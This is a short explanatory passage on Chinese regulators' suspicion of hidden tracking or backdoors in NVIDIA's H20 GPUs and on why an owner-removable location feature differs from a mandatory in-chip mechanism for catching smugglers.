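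Chinese authorities have been suspicious of location features since before Fleet Intelligence existed. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors.

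Fleet Intelligence is weak evidence for the Chinese suspicion, since its agent is open-source software that an owner can inspect and remove. It doesn't disprove the suspicion either, because most of the GPU's firmware is closed and outsiders can't check everything it does. A mandatory mechanism inside the chip would worsen the disagreement. To catch smugglers, it would have to keep working even when the owner wants it off, and a foreign government has good reason to distrust such a component in its own data centres. Publishing the design and letting independent laboratories test it could show that the mechanism only answers location requests and can't disable the chip. Buyers would still have to trust that their firmware matches the version the laboratories tested.
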